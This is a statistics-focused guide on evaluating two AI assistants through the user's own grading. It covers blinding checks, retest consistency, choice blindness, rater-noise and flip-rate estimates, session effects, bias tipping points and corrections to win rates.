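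Petroff and colleagues object that the Bang index can indicate failed blinding when both groups lean toward the same guess. In one acupuncture trial, 33 of 44 patients who had real acupuncture believed they had received it, but so did 36 of 45 who had a sham treatment. The Bang index is 0.50 for the real acupuncture group and −0.60 for the sham group, although the patients evidently couldn't tell the treatments apart. Petroff and colleagues instead subtract the share of the sham group who believed they had real acupuncture from the share of the real acupuncture group who did, which gives 75% − 80% = −5 percentage points, close to the ideal of zero.

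The two methods agree for a user who guesses in pairs. The user attributed 70% of A's answers and 30% of B's answers to A, so the difference is again 0.40. The choice of method matters only if the user grades and guesses answers one at a time, because they might then attribute most of the answers to A. In that case, the subtraction is the better method.

If the choice of assistant depends on whether the lead is 0.25 or 0.75 points, the user can ask a colleague who doesn't know either assistant's style to grade some pairs using the same written criteria. The colleague's tastes may differ, so their grades shouldn't replace the user's. But if the colleague also prefers A's answers in the pairs where the user relied on a style clue, bias is a less likely explanation for A's lead.

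## Grading some answers twice to measure your own inconsistency

A user who grades blind may still prefer one letter on Monday and reject it on Thursday. Grading some answers a second time, without knowing which are repeats, lets the user measure how often this happens.

### How often people repeat a judgment

The closest evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The queries came from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers but used stored facts about the person in only one. Participants could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same, and they didn't see their first choices the second time. They repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (73.9%) and 17 of 29 slight ones (58.6%). The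 team considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use when testing its own model.

With only 75 judgments, the 95% interval for the overall figure is 57% to 77% if the judgments are independent, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some of the 24 changes may be ties rather than reversals, because people could answer "about the same" the second time. The team picked pairs that differed substantially, so people might be less consistent when two assistants write nearly the same letter.

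Other retests used different tasks. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 paid annotators labeled 200 texts twice. The four tasks included deciding whether a text was offensive, and the team chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 people decide twice whether 96 texts were hateful. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, two annotators each relabeled 80 examples of a rhetorical habit without being told which were repeats. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people how similar the two AI answers in a pair were, and showed each person three of the pairs again with the sides swapped.

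| Study | Judgment | Wait | Same judgment again |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Preferred answer | 3 days | 68% |
| *Consistency is Key* | Label for a disputed text | 2 weeks | 74.2% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Hateful or not | 2 to 8 weeks | 74.5% |
| *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* | Annoying, legitimate, unsure or garbled | Later in the same batch | 61 of 80 (76%) and 67 of 80 (84%) |
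| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity from 1 to 5 | At least 12 pairs | 16 of 24 overall, 18 for form, 19 for meaning |

### Why the figures differ

Similar percentages can reflect different degrees of consistency, because some agreement comes from chance. Someone who tosses a coin between two answers will repeat about half of their choices. Chance agreement is higher when one label fits most items. The two annotators in the study of rhetorical habits seldom found the same examples annoying, but they gave the same label to 74% of all the examples because both considered most of them legitimate.

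Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The two annotators' 74% agreement with each other corresponds to a kappa of only 0.18. If chance agreement is 50%, the 68% retest agreement on preferred answers corresponds to a kappa of (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36. Abercrombie and colleagues report a kappa of 0.49 for hate speech.

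Self-agreement also depends on which items are graded. *Consistency is Key* used disputed texts, which are harder to label consistently, so its 74.2% self-agreement is probably lower than the same people would have reached on ordinary texts. They agreed with themselves only a little more often than with one another (66.7%). Self-agreement also varied by task, from 69.2% for judging sentiment to 80.5% for a question about grammar.

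Self-agreement varies even more between people than between tasks. In the hate speech study, it ranged from 20% to 91.6%. With two options to choose from, 20% is far worse than guessing, so that person may have mixed up the options, whose order the team had shuffled. Abercrombie and colleagues also cite a study of abusive language in which closely supervised experts reached a kappa of 0.89. A published average is therefore a poor guide to how consistent one user will be.

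Vague categories make it harder for graders to repeat their own grades. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "contact" or "exchange". The expert did this three times, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. Kappa between attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had invented the labels, but they had no written definitions. In two of the myths, the expert often started the same label one step earlier or later than in another attempt.

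How one person reads ancient myths can't establish how office workers grade letters. But a user might similarly notice the same weak paragraph in both gradings and call it "wordy" the first time and "off the point" the second. Their checklist answers would then change more than their preference.

A detailed rubric may help a user grade consistently, although it doesn't make different people agree. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators gave the same rating as before 82% of the time on five repeated questions. But on one criterion, the number of outputs each annotator rated "Below Target" ranged from 1 to 13 out of 30, because they interpreted the rubric differently. A private user only needs to apply their own interpretation consistently, so this disagreement doesn't matter to them.

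### Choice blindness

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that users can't count on noticing their own inconsistency without a test. Each of 50 people compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. After some of the choices, a new page showed only the chosen answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page secretly presented the rejected answer as their choice. People pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed.

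Choice blindness is the failure to notice that an option you chose has been swapped for one you rejected. In the first experiment on it, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then had to explain their choice, but sometimes the experimenter had secretly handed them the other face. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time.

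People can also give detailed reasons for a choice they never made. One of Wu's participants chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer as the one they had chosen. That answer wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, but the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Being able to explain a choice is therefore weak evidence that a user would make it again.

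Wu goes further and treats the result as a challenge to the idea that people have stable preferences. The experiment doesn't show that preferences are unstable, because nobody made the same choice twice. The participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, and they had no reason to distrust the page. They also had little at stake, because the prompts were written by strangers. Someone with a firm preference could miss a swap under these conditions, or notice it and not bother to object.

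Some participants evidently remembered more than they reported. In 69 of the 182 unnoticed swaps, the reason they gave fitted the answer they had chosen, which was no longer on the screen. In 42 it fitted the answer on the screen, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. AI raters did most of this sorting, so the split is approximate. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) used pupil dilation to test whether people detect swaps they don't report. Wu accepts that some people may do so.

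A retest checks more directly whether preferences are stable. If people had no stable preferences, they would choose the same answer about half the time, or less often if they called some pairs a tie. The observed 68% is higher, and so is the lower end of its interval, 57%. But people who had a stable preference on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the other 64% would also choose the same answer 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68% of the time. So the retest is evidence that people have some stable preferences, but they may still lack one for many pairs.

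People can also come to like an answer more because they believe they chose it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people have shown a stronger preference for an option they hadn't chosen seconds after it was swapped for the one they had. A user who looks up their first choice before making the second may therefore be more likely to repeat it.

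### Which pairs to repeat and how long to wait

The user should pick the repeats at random before grading starts. If they choose pairs they found difficult, they will seem less consistent than they are, and if they choose easy ones, they will seem more consistent.

With 40 prompts in random order, the user can grade the first 20 pairs in one week and the other 20 two weeks later, mixing in some or all of the first 20 again. Repeating all 20 pairs adds 40 answers to the second round, or two hours of grading at three minutes each, so it is best to spread that round over several evenings.

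The first grades stay out of sight during the second grading. Each repeated pair gets new codes and its answers swap sides, as in the sample grading sheet. A user who always picks the left answer when undecided would choose the same answer again if the sides stayed the same, and would seem consistent. Swapping the sides leads that user to pick the other answer, which reveals the inconsistency.

The user also has to wait long enough to forget the first choice. *Consistency is Key* found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported how much annotators agreed with themselves. Where the delay was known, most had collected the repeat labels in the same session as the first ones, when people may simply remember their answers. In two experiments it describes, people became less consistent as the delay grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated ratings after anything from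 a few minutes to a few days, and Li and colleagues repeated labels after one week, two weeks and a month.

Abercrombie and colleagues saw no further decline between two and eight weeks, though they had few data points. Two weeks is therefore a reasonable wait, and three days is better than an hour. Waiting for months risks confusing rater noise with a real change in the user's work.

Suppose the user would repeat 68% of their choices if they had forgotten them all, but they remember 30% of their first choices and simply make those again. Their retest agreement is then:

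0.30 + 0.70 × 0.68 = 0.776

The grader will appear to repeat nearly 78% of their choices. To check whether memory inflates this figure, they can write "remembered" beside any pair where they recall their first verdict, then calculate agreement with and without those pairs. People remember distinctive answers best, so the remaining pairs may be harder than average. The two figures give a rough range for the true agreement rate.

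### Estimating rater noise from scores

When the user scores the same answer twice, both scores include the same settled grade and any constant bias. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels these and leaves only the difference between the two random errors.

If each error has a standard deviation of σ (a measure of its typical size) and the two are independent, their variances add:

variance of the difference = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

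The standard deviation of the differences is therefore √2 × σ, and the user divides by √2 to get back to a single grade:

rater noise = standard deviation of (first score − second score) / √2

Suppose the user rescores ten answers and the differences are +2, −2, +2, −1, +1, −1, −1, 0, +1 and −1. They average zero, and their squares add up to 18. Their standard deviation, which a spreadsheet function can calculate, is √(18/9) = 1.4. Dividing that by √2 gives rater noise of 1.0 point.

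The same conversion works for the similarity ratings. When Qiu and colleagues repeated pairs, no rating changed by more than one point, which is a quarter of the range on a scale from 1 to 5. In the overall ratings, 8 of the 24 repeats changed by one point. If increases and decreases were equally common, the standard deviation of the differences was √(8/24) = 0.58, and rater noise was about 0.4 points. On a scale from 0 to 10, this is again about 1.0 point. The raters may have remembered some ratings, because a pair and its repeat could be about ten minutes apart.

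The calculation assumes that the two gradings are independent and that the noise is about equally large in both rounds. It also gives one figure for all answers, although the user may grade spreadsheet formulas more consistently than letters. With enough repeats of each type, they can calculate a separate figure for each.

Ten differences give only a rough estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for rater noise in the example runs from 0.7 to 1.8 points. With 40 rescored answers it would be about 0.8 to 1.3.

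To compare A with B, the user needs to know how much the paired difference varies between gradings. They can estimate this by applying the same formula to the paired differences. In the sample grading sheet, the meeting summary had a paired difference of −1 the first time and 0 the second, a change of one point. If the noise in the two grades of a pair is independent and each has a standard deviation of 1.0, the noise in the paired difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4. It is lower if the user's mood raises or lowers both grades together, because subtracting one grade from the other removes the shared shift.

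### Estimating the flip rate from choices

For choices, the user estimates the flip rate, ε, which is the chance that one recorded choice differs from their settled preference. The user makes the same choice twice if neither choice flips, which has a probability of (1 − ε)², or if both flip, which has a probability of ε². Retest agreement, a, is therefore:

a = ε² + (1 − ε)²

Multiplying this out gives 2ε² − 2ε + 1 = a. This quadratic equation has two solutions, and the one below one-half is:

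ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

The other solution is above one-half and would mean that the user usually chooses against their own settled preference. For a retest agreement of 68%:

ε = (1 − √0.36) / 2 = (1 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.20

A fifth of the recorded choices would then differ from the settled preference, although a third of the repeats disagreed. This flip rate is lower than the disagreement rate because an error in either of the two choices can make them disagree. By the same formula, the flip rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is 0.15 for strong preferences and 0.29 for slight ones.

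The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The user has a settled preference in every pair.
- Every pair has the same flip rate.
- The second choice is independent of the first.
- There are no ties.

If the user remembers some of their first choices, the two rounds of grading are not independent, and the estimate of the flip rate ε is too low. In the example where the user remembered 30% of their choices, agreement of 77.6% gives an estimate of 0.13, but the true rate is 0.20.

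The estimate is also too low when some pairs are harder than others. In the earlier example, people are certain about 36% of the pairs and toss a coin for the rest. A coin toss has a flip rate of 0.5, so their average is 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32, but the formula gives 0.20 because their retest agreement is 68%. In such cases, the formula gives the lowest average flip rate that fits the agreement. Calculating ε separately for strong and slight preferences removes part of this error.

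To handle ties, the user can count a repeat as half an agreement if they chose "no preference" in either round, as if they had settled each tie with a coin toss. If 8 of the 24 changes in the three-day retest involved ties, agreement would rise from 68% to 73%, and the flip rate would fall from 0.20 to 0.16.

### What 20 repeats can show

Suppose the user grades 20 pairs a second time and chooses the same answer in 14 of them. Retest agreement is then 70%, which corresponds to a flip rate of 0.18. The 95% Wilson interval for the agreement is about 48% to 85%.

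The user can convert both ends of the range to flip rates. At 85% agreement, ε is 0.08. At 48%, the formula would require the square root of a negative number, because even coin tossing produces 50% agreement on average. The user therefore uses 50% instead, which gives an ε of 0.5. The flip rate could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.5, so the user can't tell from these repeats whether the grading is very steady or random.

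The range is wide partly because agreement changes little once the flip rate is high:

| Flip rate (ε) | Retest agreement (a) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.5% |
| 0.10 | 82% |
| 0.20 | 68% |
| 0.30 | 58% |
| 0.40 | 52% |
| 0.50 | 50% |

A user with a flip rate of 0.3 and one with a flip rate of 0.5 differ by only 8 percentage points in retest agreement, which is fewer than two answers out of 20 graded twice.

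With 56 agreements in 80 repeats, the rate is still 70%, but the interval for ε narrows to about 0.12 to 0.29. Few users will repeat 80 pairs in one comparison, but a user can combine repeats from several comparisons if their criteria and the type of work stay the same. Until they have enough repeats, a user who needs a flip rate, for example to correct a win rate, can start from the published 0.20 and check whether their conclusion also holds at 0.10 and 0.30.

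Scoring each answer before choosing between them also makes better use of a small number of repeats. The 20 repeated pairs contain 40 answers, which is enough to estimate rater noise of 1.0 points to within about 0.3.

### Noise or a changed standard

After opening the key, the user can count how many changed choices went from A to B and how many went from B to A. Rater noise has no fixed direction, so if most of the changes go one way, the user's standard has probably shifted.

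In the example with 20 repeats, 6 choices changed. If each change was equally likely to go either way, the chance that all six would go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The chance of a split at least as uneven as five to one is 22%. With so few changes, only a unanimous result is good evidence of a shift.

Statisticians call this an exact McNemar test. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* applied it to the label "annoying". On the repeats, one annotator added the label three times and removed it four times, while the other added it twice and never removed it. Both results are consistent with noise.

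Yet the second annotator was the one whose share of annoying examples nearly doubled between the first batch and the second. The repeats couldn't reveal this jump because each fell in the same batch as its original. A user who grades over several weeks should therefore do the repeats in a later week than the first gradings.

For scores, the user compares the average change with its standard error. Suppose the differences between first and second scores have a standard deviation of 1.4, and the user has regraded 20 answers from each assistant. The standard error of the average change is 1.4/√20 = 0.31 for each assistant, and 0.31 × √2 = 0.44 for the difference between the two average changes. If both assistants' answers lose a point, the user has become stricter, and the paired differences between the assistants barely change. If A's answers lose 1.0 point on average and B's lose none, the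 difference is more than twice its standard error, so the user has probably started to penalize something that A does.

The next step is to look at what the answers that got lower grades the second time have in common. If they are A's longest letters, the user may have grown tired of length and should handle this like any other criteria drift.

A one-sided pattern can also come from the answers' positions on the screen. Because the answers swap sides for the second grading, a user who changes their preference has picked the same side both times. If they picked the left side twice in all six changed pairs, they probably favor the left when they are unsure.

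The user should decide beforehand which patterns to check, such as a shift toward one assistant, toward shorter answers or toward one side. A user who checks a dozen patterns afterward will probably find a one-sided shift by chance.

The user's standard may have shifted even if the changes balance. Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators switched to more specific labels while their total number of labels barely changed. A user who starts to value brevity might move toward B on letters and toward A on summaries, and the two shifts would cancel in the overall count. Sorting the changes by type of task can reveal this, but 6 changes are too few to divide up, so the reasons the user wrote down in each round are more informative than the counts.

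## How grading error widens the interval on estimated utility

A user who has graded some answers twice knows roughly how much their grades vary. This variation makes A's average lead less certain, but the user can easily count it twice or miss errors that affect many grades at once.

### Rater noise in an average lead

For any one prompt, the recorded paired difference contains the noise from two grades:

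recorded difference = settled difference + noise in A's grade − noise in B's grade

The settled difference varies with the prompt and with the answers the two assistants happen to write. Call its variance T. The noise in each grade has a standard deviation of σ. If all three parts are independent, their variances add:

variance of one recorded difference = T + σ² + σ² = T + 2σ²

variance of the average over n prompts = (T + 2σ²) / n

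The standard error is the square root of the second variance. Suppose the user grades 30 prompts and T is 2.25, which means that the settled differences typically lie about 1.5 points from their average. The effect of rater noise is then:

| Rater noise (σ) | Variance of one difference | Standard error | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 1.0 | 4.25 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
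| 2.0 | 10.25 | 0.58 | 1.20 |

With 30 prompts, the half-width (the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval) is 2.05 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, because the user estimates the spread from only 30 differences. Small amounts of noise widen the interval only slightly because the formula squares σ. Rater noise of 0.5 points makes the interval about a tenth wider than a perfectly consistent grader's, while noise of 2 points more than doubles the width.

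### What the ordinary interval already contains

The user can calculate the interval without knowing T or σ. They enter the 30 recorded differences in a spreadsheet, find their standard deviation, divide it by √30 and multiply by 2.05 to get the half-width. The standard deviation already includes the spread from rater noise. With σ = 1, it will be about √4.25 = 2.06, which gives a half-width of 0.77.

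The noise a user measures with hidden repeats should not be added to the variance of the observations, which already includes it. Adding it would make the variance of the average (4.25 + 2)/30 and the half-width 0.93. If A leads by 0.9 points, the correct interval runs from 0.13 to 1.67, but the wider one runs from −0.03 to 1.83 and wrongly leaves open which assistant is better. JCGM (2008), an international guide to uncertainty in measurement, warns against this "double-count". A separately estimated source of error should be included only to the extent that it has not already made the observations vary.

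The same reasoning applies to benchmarks. In 2024, Miller showed that on question-and-answer tests of language models, the ordinary standard error accounts for both the choice of questions and the randomness in a model's answers. A human grader adds another source of randomness, which the ordinary standard error also accounts for.

Measuring σ is still useful because it shows how much of the uncertainty comes from grading. In the example, rater noise accounts for 2 of the 4.25 units of variance, or 47%, and the user can estimate T by subtracting 2 from 4.25. This split helps the user decide whether to grade the same answers again or collect new prompts.

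Another mistake is to grade the same 30 pairs on several occasions, calculate A's average lead each time, and base the interval on how much those averages vary. That interval is too narrow because the variation reflects only rater noise, with a standard error of √(2/30) = 0.26, and leaves out the chance that next month's prompts suit B better. Wang considers such an interval appropriate only when no other questions matter, as in a driving test with a published list of questions. It would suit a user who writes the same five reports every month, but few people's work is that predictable.

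Published rankings sometimes have this problem. Messing reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks and bases its intervals on repeated attempts at those tasks. These intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and the software that runs each model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

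Entering repeated gradings as extra spreadsheet rows has a similar effect, because the calculation treats two grades for the same pair as two separate prompts. The user should either leave the repeats out or average them with the first grades, so that each prompt has one row.

### Why grading side by side helps

So far, the noise in A's grade has been independent of the noise in B's. In side-by-side grading, the part that the two errors share cancels. If their correlation is ρ, the variance of one difference becomes:

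T + 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.4, the noise term falls from 2 to 1.2, the standard error from 0.38 to 0.34, and the half-width from 0.77 to 0.69. The spreadsheet calculation already reflects this improvement, because the recorded differences vary less.

A shared error adds up when the user sums measurements but cancels when the user subtracts one from another. JCGM gives an example with ten resistors, all calibrated against the same standard, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms. Connected in series, the ten have a combined uncertainty of 1 ohm, because the same error enters ten times. Treating the errors as independent would give only 0.32 ohms. The standard's error disappears, however, from the difference between two of these resistors. A comparison of two assistants is also a difference, so the user benefits from making the errors in the two grades as similar as possible.

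The user loses this benefit by calculating one interval for A's average score and another for B's, then checking whether they overlap. Suppose each assistant's 30 scores have a standard deviation of 2.2. Each average then has a standard error of 0.40. If the user treats the two averages as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(0.40² + 0.40²) = 0.57. But answers to the same prompt tend to get similar scores, and Miller subtracts a term for this correlation:

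standard error of the difference = √(0.40² + 0.40² − 2 × 0.40 × 0.40 × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.56, the result is again 0.38. The gain from pairing can also be large on benchmarks. In an example from Wang with 164 coding problems, two models had to differ by 11 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable without pairing, and by 8 points with it.

### Session effects that the interval misses

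Now suppose the user grades all of A's answers on Monday and all of B's on Tuesday, and that their strictness varies between sittings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The two session effects no longer cancel, and their variances add to that of the average lead:

variance of the average lead = 4.25/30 + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.14 + 0.50 = 0.64

The standard error is √0.64 = 0.80, more than twice the 0.38 the user would calculate. Only the first term depends on the number of prompts, so even thousands of prompts would not bring the standard error below √0.50 = 0.71.

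The ordinary interval misses this error completely because, like a constant bias, it shifts every paired difference equally. As the user adds prompts, the interval shrinks while most of the error remains:

| Prompts | Ordinary half-width | Actual standard error | How often the interval contains the true difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 66% |
| 120 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 39% |
| 480 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 20% |

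Intervals failed in the same way in Messing's test of AI judges on Chatbot Arena data. Intervals based on one judge and one version of its instructions were reasonably reliable at 100 matches, but at 2,000 they contained the correct value only 78% of the time. The correct value was defined as the average over three judges and five versions of the instructions. In two other applications, on safety and on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that allowed for such choices. The user's grading session is comparable to the single judge. It is one of many possible sessions, and grading more answers in it doesn't show how the user would have graded in the others.

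Laboratories that calibrate instruments also distinguish short-term noise from day-to-day changes. The NIST handbook page *Type A evaluations for calibration designs* treats a day's effect as constant within one calibration but different in the next. If day-to-day changes dominate, taking more measurements in the same calibration does little to reduce the uncertainty.

The best remedy is to grade both answers to each prompt in the same sitting. A user who has already graded them in separate sittings can partly correct the comparison by scoring the same ten saved answers in both sittings and subtracting the average change. This removes a variance of 0.50 but adds 2 × 1²/10 = 0.20 from rater noise, so the standard error falls from 0.80 to 0.58.

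Grading in pairs cancels only a shift that affects both assistants equally. A user who is impatient one evening might mark down A's long letters but not B's short ones. If such effects make A's lead vary between evenings with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, grading all the pairs in one evening gives a standard error of √(0.14 + 0.09) = 0.48. Spreading them over three evenings reduces it to 0.41. Comparing A's average lead across evenings would reveal only a very large effect, because with ten pairs per evening each average has a standard error of 0.65.

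Clusters of related prompts also make the ordinary interval too narrow. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

If the user's 30 prompts come from ten projects with three prompts each, the simplest correction is to average the paired differences within each project and calculate the interval from the ten averages. If differences from the same project have a correlation of 0.3, the half-width grows from 0.77 to 1.08, so the interval around a lead of 0.9 points would now include zero.

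### How much bias would change the answer

No calculation from the grades alone can show how large a constant bias is. The user can instead work out how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. If A leads by 0.9 points with a half-width of 0.77, the lower end of the interval is 0.13. If knowing or suspecting the model's name gave A an undeserved 0.13 points on average, the corrected interval would reach zero. This is the tipping point:

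tipping point = average lead − half-width = 0.9 − 0.77 = 0.13

A grading bias of 0.13 points in A's favor would be enough to make it unclear whether A is better, although A would still be ahead on the best estimate. A bias of 0.9 points in A's favor would account for the whole lead. If the bias were against A, its true lead would be larger than the measured one.

The user then compares the tipping point with the bias they could plausibly have. The tipping point, 0.13 points, is very small on a scale from 0 to 10. If the model names were visible during grading, a colleague's enthusiasm for A could easily have biased the grades by more than that, and the result would be weak evidence that A is better.

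If the names were hidden, the user can calculate the Bang index from their guesses about which model wrote each answer. With 18 of 30 right, the index is 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20. The belief that an answer came from A would then have to add 0.13/0.20 = 0.65 points to its lead over the other answer before the sign of the result became unclear. This is more reassuring, but 30 guesses give only a rough estimate of the index. It could be as high as 0.5, in which case about a quarter of a point would be enough.

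When two models are nearly tied, a small constant grading error can make the worse one look clearly better. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), AI judges marked two models' answers to mathematics questions as right or wrong. The models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points. One judge's raw verdicts put the slightly better model 4.6 points behind, with a 95% interval from −7.8 to −1.6. The judge made different errors on the two models' answers, so the errors didn't cancel.

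A user who prefers a single interval can treat the bias as another source of uncertainty. When only the limits of an error are known, JCGM suggests treating every value between them as equally likely. For limits of −0.5 and +0.5 points, the variance is 0.5²/3 = 0.083. Adding this to the variance of the average lead, 0.142, gives a standard error of 0.47 and a half-width of about 0.94, so the interval would just include zero.

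This method suits someone who doesn't know which assistant they favor. It is too lenient for a user who knows they like A, because their bias probably goes in one direction. It also turns a guess about the limits into a precise-looking number. The tipping point doesn't require that guess, and other people can compare it with their own view of how biased the user might be.

### Correcting a win rate

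Noise in scores widens the interval but doesn't shift the average lead. When the user chooses between two answers instead of scoring them, noise also pulls the win rate toward 50%. If the user's settled preference is A on every prompt but they record the opposite choice on a fifth of them, A wins only 80% of the time, because there are no prompts where they prefer B and could mistakenly choose A.

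Call the share of prompts on which the user's settled preference is for A the true win rate. A gets a recorded win when the user prefers A and doesn't flip, or prefers B and does:

observed win rate = true win rate × (1 − ε) + (1 − true win rate) × ε

This simplifies to:

observed win rate = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true win rate

Solving for the true win rate gives the correction:

true win rate = (observed win rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

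The formula comes from medicine. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows how to estimate the share of people with a disease from a test that makes mistakes. If 10% have the disease and the test is wrong for 20% of both sick and healthy people, 26% will test positive, because most people are healthy and a fifth of them get false positives. The formula recovers the true share: (0.26 − 0.20)/0.60 = 10%. The general version allows different error rates for sick and healthy people. Researchers now apply it to AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this using a sample of answers that people have also graded.

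Suppose the user prefers A on 26 of 40 prompts and has a flip rate of 0.20. The observed win rate is 65%, and its 95% interval by the usual formula is 0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/40), or 50.2% to 79.8%. Correcting all three numbers gives:

estimate: (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 75%

lower end: (0.502 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 50.4%

upper end: (0.798 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 99.6%

A's true win rate is therefore probably above 65%, but the user knows less about it than the original interval suggested. If they had recorded 75% with no flips, the interval from 40 prompts would have been 62% to 88%.

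The correction can't turn an unclear winner into a clear one. Symmetric flips leave a 50% win rate at 50%, because as many choices flip toward A as away from it. For any other win rate, the correction multiplies the distance from 50% by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.67 here. The interval's half-width grows by the same factor, so the corrected interval includes 50% if and only if the original did.

In this example, 26 wins in 40 are suggestive but borderline, and the correction doesn't make them more convincing. Wilson's method gives an interval of 49.5% to 77.9% before the correction and 49% to 96% after it.

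Fiedler cites earlier work by Greiner showing that the correction can increase the estimate's typical error, because it magnifies chance variation along with the win rate. With 40 prompts, a flip rate of 0.20 and a true win rate of 75%, the raw and corrected figures both have a root-mean-square error of about 13 percentage points. If the true rate is 60%, the error is 9 points for the raw figure and still 13 for the corrected one. The user needs the correction to estimate how often they really prefer A, but can use the raw count to see which assistant is ahead.

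### An uncertain flip rate

The user doesn't know ε exactly, and 20 repeats can leave it anywhere from 0.08 to 0.5. Recalculating the result for several flip rates shows how much depends on it:

| Flip rate (ε) | Corrected win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| 0.10 | 69% | 50% to 87% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 50% to nearly 100% |
| 0.30 | 88% | 50% to 100% |

For flip rates above 35%, the formula gives a true win rate of more than 100%. A user who flips 40% of their choices would pick A at most 60% of the time on average, so A could win 26 of 40 comparisons (65%) only by chance. The observed win rate is therefore weak evidence against a very high flip rate.

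Lee and colleagues combine both uncertainties in one interval. For a single flip rate with a standard error of s, the same reasoning gives:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n + (2w − 1)² × s²) / (1 − 2ε)

Here p is the observed win rate (0.65) and w is the corrected one (0.75). After about 80 repeats, s is roughly 0.04, and the half-width rises only from 24.6 to 25.5 percentage points. The lower end falls from 50.4% to 49.5% only because the formula treats the uncertainty as equal in both directions; no flip rate below one-half can move the corrected win rate across 50%. This approximation is poor when s is large, so the table is a better guide for a user with few repeats.

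### Flips that favor one assistant

The correction assumes that a preference for A is as likely to flip as a preference for B. A user who likes A and can recognize its style may flip 10% of their settled preferences for A but 30% of those for B. If the assistants are equally good, A then wins 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 60% of the recorded choices. Correcting with the average flip rate of 20% raises A's share to 67%, further from the true 50%.

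Hidden repeats can't reveal grading errors that favor A. If a preference for B is recorded as a preference for A 30% of the time, the grades on a repeated pair are as likely to change from B to A as from A to B. The changes therefore balance, even though A gets too many wins overall. The user has to rely on blinding instead.

Fiedler reports a case in which such a correction made the estimate worse. On biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but an AI judge was much worse at grading the better model's answers. The judge's raw verdicts put the better model 12.7 points behind. Correcting them as if the judge made the same errors on both models' answers put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval from −49.3 to −19.4.

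Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which equals 1 − 2ε when the flip rate ε is symmetric. The correction divides by J, so it magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, and it does so more as the grader gets noisier. This is a reason to leave the win rate uncorrected if the user could often tell which answer was A's.

### Flips on close calls

A single flip rate is also inaccurate when the user flips more often on close calls than on clear ones. AI judges are also steadier on some questions than on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models repeatedly compared the same answers to 29 questions. They changed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average, but one never changed its verdict on 8 questions and the other never did on 10. On their least stable questions, they changed their verdicts 46% and 56% of the time.

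Suppose the user has 100 prompts. On 40 of them, one answer is better by 3 points, and the user flips 5% of the time. On the other 60 the gap is only half a point, and the user flips 40% of the time. A is better on most of the clear pairs and B on most of the close ones:

| Pairs | Settled preference for A | Settled preference for B | Expected recorded wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 clear | 32 | 8 | 30.8 |
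| 60 close | 15 | 45 | 27.0 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 57.8 |

The user's settled preference is for B on 53 prompts, but they will record about 58 wins for A. Flips rarely change A's many clear wins, but they split B's many narrow wins almost evenly between the two assistants. The noise therefore changes which assistant appears to win more often, which it couldn't do if the flip rate were constant.

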